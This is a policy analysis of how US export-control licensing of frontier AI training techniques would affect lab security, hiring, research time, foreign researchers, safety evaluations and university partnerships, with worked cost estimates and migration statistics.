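A week before the commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order on AI and national security that took the opposite approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help protect the most advanced American AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence, joint security research and better protection for data centers. The agencies' 120-day deadline was October 3, six days before Alfozan's arrest.

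This could make up for the largest weakness in a lab's own vetting. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive counterintelligence information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. The lab would benefit from what the intelligence agencies know without holding a report that California law might let the employee request. They also suggest that Congress override the state's procedural rules, but only for a small number of sensitive AI jobs.

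But the words "may include" leave the agencies free to offer no vetting help, and the memorandum gives companies no right to demand it. The memorandum also doesn't name a standard for judging people or an official to make the decision. Labs can decline any help offered, a gap that licensing would fill.

An employee would also find it hard to challenge a secret recommendation. A researcher who lost access to her project might never learn that an analyst had confused her with someone else or misread an old research partnership. This worry is plausible after the China Initiative. The agencies could reduce the risk by having a second analyst review every negative recommendation and by telling the employee as much of the reason as they safely could.

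### Favoring American citizens

Others would focus less on distinguishing among foreign employees and instead have fewer of them in sensitive jobs. Dwoskin and colleagues report that some technology leaders see the industry's dependence on foreign talent as a security risk. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) covers the "America First AI Policy" of Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger limits on AI.

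A rule that reserved access for citizens would at least cover the green card holders. With the invented numbers above, it would apply to 220 of the lab's 1,000 employees and cover 4,400 of the 5,180 units of risk, or 85 percent, well above the 46 percent that licensing covers. But on the same assumptions, only about four of those 220 people would leak anything in a given year. To stop them, the lab would also exclude about 216 others and lose much of the talent it depends on. If *r* were 5 instead of 20, the rule would cover 59 percent of the risk.

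The federal ban on citizenship discrimination would generally prevent a lab from adopting such a rule by itself. Visa restrictions would be easier to impose lawfully because they keep people from entering the country, but they wouldn't affect an engineer who had already been in the United States for ten years.

The citizens who remained would include naturalized citizens with family abroad and others with debts or grudges. An employer that took citizenship as proof of trustworthiness might well watch them less carefully than before.

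### Putting basic security first

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports security researchers' view that the arrest is a reason for AI companies to tighten their control over what employees can access. On this view, a lab should worry more about how much any one employee could take than about who its employees are.

AI labs have started to restrict and monitor their own staff. A Financial Times investigation, as summarized by Constantin, found that OpenAI now walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and told the newspaper that it also runs strict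 personnel vetting.

The OpenAI case supports this approach more than it supports licensing or vetting. A license would have limited what the company could tell Alfozan, but prosecutors accuse him of recording meetings he had no permission to attend. A security team found the recorder by searching the room. Forlini points to a later failure, since Alfozan was allegedly able to get back into that room on October 5, after the discovery. OpenAI says it was coordinating the timing of his dismissal with the FBI, so investigators may have had reasons for not alerting him.

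Limits on access apply to everyone, so they don't require a lab to guess *r*. They also give the lab one of the main benefits of licensing, because an employee who never learns the data mixture can't leak it by accident, whatever her nationality. A lab that kept each technique to the people working on it would have less need to investigate everyone else.

An AI lab that restricts access to its training methods would still have to investigate the employees who know them in full. Some employees need that knowledge to improve the methods, and access controls don't protect the secret from them.

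## What licensing would cost labs in hiring and research

Frontier labs don't publish their researchers' immigration status, so outsiders can't say how many would need a license. Most statistics in the debate cover larger groups that include citizens and green card holders.

### Who would need a license

The most quoted figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that 70 percent of 217 AI researchers at US institutions were "foreign-born or foreign-educated". Fifty of the 217 came from China and 14 from India. The study drew them from three overlapping lists of 100 researchers: those who published the most between 2010 and 2021, those whose papers were cited most, and those with the highest h-index, a score that combines publications and citations.

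One foreign degree was enough to count, so the group could include an American with a master's from Oxford. CSET made no claims about anyone's legal status. About 74 percent of the 217 worked mainly at universities, and most were late in their careers or had retired. Many of the immigrants among them have probably had green cards or citizenship for years.

MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and classified them only by the country of their first degree. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share of these researchers worldwide with a first degree from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022. Among those working at US institutions in 2022, 38 percent had a first degree from China and 37 percent from the United States, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel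 US dominance in AI*.

The Carnegie Endowment took over the project and used a much larger sample, with more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. Its *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports that the Chinese-educated share of researchers working in the United States had risen by another 4 percentage points, which would make it about 42 percent if MacroPolo's 38 percent is the starting point.

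The country where someone earned their first degree is a poor guide to whether they need a license. Many people who graduated in Beijing twenty years ago are now Americans. Counting by first degree also misses Chinese citizens who came to the United States for college. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China but earned his first degree at Berkeley, so he would count as American talent.

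The most useful figure for licensing comes from an older, small survey. *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reported answers from 254 people who had earned AI PhDs at top US universities in the previous ten years. Of the 211 who worked in the United States, 76 were not citizens. Among the 69 who gave their status, 72 percent had temporary visas and 28 percent had green cards. If the same split holds for all 76, about 55 people, or 26 percent of the 211, would have needed a license to learn something that BIS controlled for every country.

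| Group | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born or foreign-educated | 70% | 217 leading researchers at US institutions, 2010–2021 |
| First degree from China | 38% | NeurIPS authors at US institutions, 2022 |
| Not a US citizen | 36% | 211 recent US AI PhDs working in the country, 2019 |
| Neither a citizen nor a green card holder | About 26% | The same 211 |

A control aimed at China and a few other countries would cover fewer people. The hypothetical lab in the leak calculation had 1,000 researchers, 120 of whom needed licenses. Those numbers would fit a lab where a quarter of the researchers had temporary visas and a little under half of those came from the covered countries. A real lab could differ a lot, since many of its researchers have no PhD and the survey is seven years old. If BIS covered every country, as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did, the hypothetical lab would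 need about 260 licenses.

### What the wait would cost

If BIS put the lab's training techniques on the control list without warning, and each of the 120 people waited two months for a license, the lab would lose 240 person-months. Its 1,000 researchers work 12,000 person-months a year, so the loss would be 2 percent of the year's research.

The real average for export licenses of all kinds in 2025, 62 days, gives almost the same answer: 245 person-months. Refusals make a bigger difference. Let *N* be the number of people who need licenses, *w* the wait in months and *q* the share whom BIS refuses. Someone who is refused loses the rest of the year as well as the wait, so the first-year loss is:

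*N* × [*w* + *q*(12 − *w*)]

| Assumption | Wait | Refused | Person-months lost in the first year | Share of the lab's research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month wait | 2 months | None | 240 | 2.0% |
| Average for all licenses, 2025 | 62 days | None | 245 | 2.0% |
| The same wait, with the overall denial rate for fiscal 2023 | 62 days | 2% | 269 | 2.2% |
| Exports to China, fiscal 2022 | 77 days | 30% | 646 | 5.4% |
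| Presumption of denial | 2 months | 90% | 1,320 | 11.0% |
| The longer waits that exporters report | 12 months or more | Any | 1,440 | 12.0% |

The 90 percent figure is a guess at what a presumption of denial would mean in practice. The 30 percent figure is probably too high as a refusal rate because it includes applications that BIS returned without a decision, and exporters presumably refiled some of those.

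At the rates for China in 2022, the lab would lose about 1,640 person-months to refusals over the four years that a license normally lasts, compared with about 304 to waiting. A government could therefore reduce the harm to labs more by changing whom it approves than by hiring more licensing officers.

These sums are too high in one respect, because they count a researcher without a license as idle. If the work she could do without one were half as valuable as her usual work, the losses would halve. BIS could also remove most of the wait by announcing the rule some months ahead and accepting applications before it took effect, or by issuing a general license as it did for quantum computing.

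The lab would also lose less research time after the first year. If it hired 30 people a year who needed licenses and each waited two months, it would lose 60 person-months, or half a percent of its research. It could file some of those applications while the new hires were still waiting for visas. Across the industry, there might not be many newcomers each year. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that nearly 1,000 people who received H-1B visas in 2024 worked in AI occupations. Most of them would never see a frontier lab's training recipe, but the estimate leaves out university researchers and people on other visas.

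But these estimates are too low if all the labs apply at once. Five labs of this size would file 600 applications in the same week, well over half the number BIS was receiving per year in 2008. Licensing officers would also have to judge a kind of technology they had never handled, so the first applications would probably take longer than average.

Some person-months are also worth more than others. If the person who designed the data mixture has to stay away from it for two months, the lab loses more than two months of an average researcher's work, and her colleagues have to spend time working out what she would have told them.

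### Whether researchers would leave or stay away

If licensing drove six of the 120 people to resign and the lab couldn't replace them, it would lose 72 person-months a year. After four years the loss would reach 288 person-months, more than the 240 from the original two-month wait for all 120. So the estimate depends heavily on whether restrictions make researchers leave or stop others from applying.

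The available evidence is about visas and political tension, not export licenses. In the 2019 survey, 60 percent of non-citizen researchers working in the United States reported significant difficulties with the immigration system, and more than three-quarters of those said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. Among the 43 PhDs who had already left, a third called the immigration system extremely relevant to their decision, while 57 percent said the same of family obligations abroad and 60 percent of jobs abroad.

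Few top Chinese AI researchers working in the United States seem to leave. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's first sample who had earned their first degree in China and were working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

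During those years, the government restricted Chinese students' visas, prosecutors brought espionage-related cases against Chinese scientists that often collapsed, and the pandemic cut off travel. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Yet the 87 percent who stayed is close to the historical rate of about 90 percent for Chinese PhD graduates in the United States.

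This is good evidence that established researchers put up with a great deal. It is weaker evidence about licensing, because someone who was already publishing at a top conference in 2019 has had years to get a green card. A visa problem also puts a researcher's right to live in the country at risk, whereas a refused license would let her stay but keep her from the work she came to do. She might well move to an American university or a company the rule didn't cover, so the lab would lose her even though she stayed in the country.

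Counting the people who leave can also understate the damage. One of the ten who went to China, Yang Zhilin, earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best open models.

#### The 30-to-1 ratio

In October 2026 the New York Times reported, citing the Carnegie study, that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had "made the opposite journey" (reprinted in The Straits Times as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*, 2026). IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) took this to mean that one researcher moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America.

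That is almost certainly a misreading. Carnegie's 2022 figure is 46 people of Chinese origin working in the United States for every one of US origin working in China, where "origin" means the country of a person's first degree. A researcher who earns her first degree in China, spends ten years at Google and then goes home is counted as a person of Chinese origin working in China, so her return isn't recorded as a move. The ratio therefore shows that few researchers with US first degrees work in China, but not how many Chinese researchers are going back.

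Carnegie's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States roughly equals the number in the sample who worked in the country minus the number who took their first degree there. It therefore reflects decades of migration rather than the balance for 2025.

#### Fewer arrivals

The signs are clearer that Chinese researchers are not coming in the first place. The share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Among all authors in Carnegie's sample, the share working in China rose from 27 to 41 percent over the same period, while the share working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent.

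Carnegie suggests two causes: China's AI industry has more jobs to offer, and the United States has made visas harder to get. Their effects are hard to separate. The consultancy BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) notes that the fall in tech workers moving to the United States began more than two years before the recent policy changes, and attributes most of it to weaker hiring and lower mobility worldwide. MacroPolo had also found that the share of top researchers worldwide who work outside their home country fell by 13 percentage points between 2019 and 2022. But experts quoted by IANS pointed out that many people in the 2025 data chose where to study or work several years earlier, so the data may not yet reflect the newest restrictions.

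Some early signs are bad. Huxiu's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that applications from abroad to American PhD programs fell by 21 percent for 2026–27 and student visas by 23 percent. It also reports that the Department of Homeland Security has set a $100,000 charge for foreign graduates who want to work under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them take a job for one to three years after a degree. In the 2019 survey, 84 percent of the non-citizen PhDs working in the United States had used OPT.

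If the $100,000 charge lasts, labs would have fewer new graduates who needed licenses, so the estimated total delay would shrink. But a lab would have to pay the charge before each of these graduates could start, and it might not do so for someone who might then be refused access to the project it wanted her for.

White House policy on foreign talent has been inconsistent. According to *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026), the 2025 National Security Strategy said that global talent "undercuts American workers", but a new strategy in August 2026 promised to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security. A license requirement would hurt hiring most if visa rules tightened at the same time, because applicants would see both as signs that they are unwelcome.

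#### Where they would go instead

China has offered foreign scientists grants and a new visa that requires no invitation from a Chinese employer, but has had little success with people who aren't Chinese. An Indian or British researcher who gave up on an American lab would probably go home or to another Western country. Chinese researchers, who are the most likely to need a license, have a much better alternative in China than they did ten years ago.

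That would matter less to China than it once did. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a Stanford and Hoover Institution study which found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. The study concludes that visa limits and export controls can't close the talent gap by themselves. So the case for keeping a Chinese researcher in San Francisco rests more on what she contributes to the American lab than on keeping her from a Chinese one.

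A researcher named Li at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, told Channel NewsAsia that under restrictions, elite scientists and founders would still find ways to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers would move less. According to a summary in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li added that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning the unwritten skill people learn by working together. A famous researcher could probably find a lab willing to wait six months for her license, but a new graduate who needed one might not get an offer.

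### Working around people without licenses

While the applications are pending, the lab's other 880 researchers also have to change how they work. If 12 percent of the staff can't hear about the recipe, the chance that a meeting of *k* people chosen at random includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.88<sup>*k*</sup>. That is 40 percent for four people, 54 percent for six and 72 percent for ten. In more than half of its six-person meetings, then, the lab would have to leave someone out, avoid the subject or hold the discussion twice.

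Labs don't assign people to teams at random, and a lab that grouped them by who has a license would hold fewer mixed meetings. But it would also have to divide its code the same way. If the recipe moved to a closed repository, an engineer without a license who changed a shared data tool could no longer run the tests that show whether her change broke the training run. Someone else would have to run them and describe any failure to her without explaining what the recipe does.

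#### Logging internal models

The lab would also have to monitor its own AI models. A model that can search internal documents, or was trained on them, could reveal a controlled technique to anyone who asks. Just Security recommends logging prompts and answers, which would deter misuse and give the lab the records it would need if it had to report a violation.

Reviewing an internal assistant's logs would take much more work than keeping them. If each of the 120 people without licenses sent the assistant 50 requests a day, the lab would have 6,000 exchanges to check. At a minute each, that is 100 hours of reading a day, or full-time work for about a dozen people. The reviewers would need to know the recipe well enough to recognize a piece of it, so they would have to be people who either don't need a license or already have one. In practice the lab would use software to pick out suspicious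 answers, and that software would need a good description of the recipe.

Blocking the assistant's access to the recipe would be simpler if the lab did it for every employee without a license. Those employees would have a less useful tool than their colleagues. For a researcher who uses it all day, this might be a bigger loss than missing a weekly meeting.

#### Foreign offices

An older analysis by MacroPolo found that most of Europe's top AI researchers outside universities worked for American companies with large European offices, such as Google DeepMind in London and Google's lab in Zurich. A control aimed at China would affect only some of the people in these offices, mainly Chinese citizens without permanent residency in a European country. A control on every destination would stop the lab from sending the recipe to London until BIS licensed the export, and the wait could halt a whole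 office's work.

A lab that hired a Chinese researcher in Toronto instead of San Francisco would still need a license to explain the recipe to her until she became a Canadian permanent resident. After that, the lab could explain it to her there or on a visit to California without one. U.S. permanent residency would also end the need for a license, so the rule would give labs a reason to put some of their best people in countries that grant residency faster than the United States does. The research, the jobs and much of the unwritten knowledge would move with them.

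A lab could even develop its most sensitive techniques abroad, so that they never became American technology. This would be hard for a company whose offices share one codebase, but each license refusal would increase the incentive to do it.

### Outside experts and safety evaluations

Export rules already affect the tests that major AI labs run before releasing a model to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. BIS controls unpublished information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins, so showing a foreign expert the results of a test can be a deemed export. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) note in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, published in Lawfare, that many of the best biosecurity experts come from countries such as Canada, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union.

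The tests can produce controlled information at several points. Evaluators ask a model to design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory procedures, hold long conversations with it about weapon designs, and record how easily someone can get around its safeguards. A Canadian who writes prompts to draw out a method for making ricin, or a British employee who reads an American contractor's test plan, may be receiving controlled technology. One round of testing could require several authorizations from two departments for different people.

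Getting permission can take a month or more, while competing labs want to finish the tests in weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues see three bad choices for a lab: delay the release, test with Americans only, or risk breaking the law. A lab might also be tempted to test less. The article gives no example of an evaluation delayed by an application, so it shows how a delay would arise but not how often one does. However, OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", and asked for general authorizations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

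The problem is smaller under the EAR than it may seem from that list. Much of the relevant biological technology can go without a license to members of the Australia Group, 43 mostly Western participants that try to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. That covers most of the foreign experts a lab would want. BIS can also issue a single authorization that lets a lab share technology repeatedly with a named person for several years. The State Department's weapons rules are much stricter. Their usual exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude biological agents, so a lab may have to keep even close allies' citizens away from anything that could count as weapons data.

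Bloomfield and colleagues want both agencies to confirm that good-faith testing is lawful, promise quick decisions and create narrow exemptions for approved organizations. They also acknowledge that the law gives companies a reason to test a public model carefully before release, since they could be liable for what it tells foreigners.

A control on training techniques would usually interfere less with this kind of testing. An outside expert who asks a finished model about ricin doesn't need to know its data mixture. But some evaluators need to know how a model was trained, for instance to find out whether the test questions were in its training data, or why a safeguard fails in one language and not another. If these evaluators were foreign and BIS required a license for their country, the lab would probably give them less information instead of waiting for one, and their evaluation would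 be a weaker check on the lab.

The effect on hiring and research would depend mainly on which countries' nationals needed a license. BIS can spare most allied experts by exempting their countries in advance, as it does in the biological rules.

### What chip companies and universities have done

Supporters of licensing can point out that chip companies have been subject to it for decades and still lead the world in design. About 40 percent of high-skilled semiconductor workers in the United States come from abroad, mostly from India and China, according to a 2020 study by Hunt and Zwetsloot that CSET cites. An industry can therefore comply with the deemed export rule and still hire foreign engineers.

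The comparison with American chip companies offers limited reassurance because they haven't had to operate with BIS refusing licenses for a large share of their Chinese engineers. BIS has softened its newest chip controls for foreign staff with exemptions and a general license, and in the one earlier year with good figures it approved nearly every application. The companies have therefore shown only that they can manage paperwork and reporting.

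Chip companies can also limit who knows their secrets more easily than AI labs can. An engineer can work on one part of a chip, or one machine in a factory, without learning how the others work, but a lab's researchers often need to see the whole training recipe to know whether a change to one part of it has helped.

Leading universities have mostly refused export-controlled work. Harvard, MIT and Stanford all turn it down, according to Axios. If BIS controlled AI techniques, companies could lose university partners in some of the fastest-moving research, and universities could lose company funding. Steve Eisner, Stanford's head of export compliance, also worried that accepting controlled work might deter the best foreign students from applying.

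Most graduate students in the field are foreign nationals, and CSET found in 2019 that the number of American graduate students in AI-related programs had not grown since 1990. A professor who accepted a controlled project might have trouble finding anyone to work on it.

Frontier labs' existing secrecy would limit this loss. A lab that already withholds its data mixture from universities would not lose a collaboration if BIS forbade sharing it. The people affected would be those who work at both a lab and a university. In September 2022, about 14 percent of the 217 leading researchers CSET studied held both industry and university posts. A foreign professor who spends two days a week at a lab might need a license for those two days, even if BIS exempted full-time staff.

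### A rule for one small team

BIS could limit these costs by controlling only a few techniques instead of everything a lab knows. If the lab also let only a few people learn them, very few would need licenses. Just Security argues about sensitive access in general that a good control plan "confines that cost to a small set of roles".

Suppose the rule covers only the data mixture and the reinforcement learning recipe, and that five of the 20 people who develop them need licenses. With a two-month wait, the lab would lose 10 person-months instead of 240. Those 10 person-months are less than 0.1 percent of the lab's research for the year.

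The team would lose a quarter of its work for two months. Mixed meetings would also be more common than in the lab at large. If six of the team's 20 members meet, there is an 87 percent chance that the group includes at least one of the five who lack a required license, compared with 54 percent for a meeting of six people from across the lab. People join such a team because they are unusually good at this work, so one of the five may have invented the method that the others are trying to improve.

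People outside the team also need the techniques. Engineers who keep the training run going have to know when the data changes, researchers who study the model's faults want to know what it learned from, and managers compare recipes to choose between them. If 100 other people needed some of the details and 12 percent of them needed licenses, the lab would wait for 12 more people and lose another 24 person-months. The total would be 34 person-months, about a seventh of the original 240. Narrowing the rule therefore reduces the lost time even when these people are counted, provided the lab can identify them.

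But the saving disappears if the few people who wait hold up everyone else, and a count of person-months doesn't include the resulting losses. A lab might plan a large training run for March that depends on one person's recipe. If her license arrives in May, the others can work on something different, but the chips set aside for the run sit idle or go to a less important project, and a competitor gains two months.

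The manager of that team would see the risk before anyone applied for a license, and could easily avoid it by filling the next vacancy with someone who doesn't need one. Federal law generally allows this, as long as national origin plays no part. The lab would then report almost no delay, and BIS would receive almost no applications.

People on visas could not do the most important work until they had green cards. In the 2019 survey, PhDs who stayed in the United States were more likely than those who left to have chosen their jobs for interesting technical challenges and the chance to grow. A rule that covered only 20 people could still influence a candidate abroad who was choosing between an American lab and one at home, if those 20 had the jobs she wanted.
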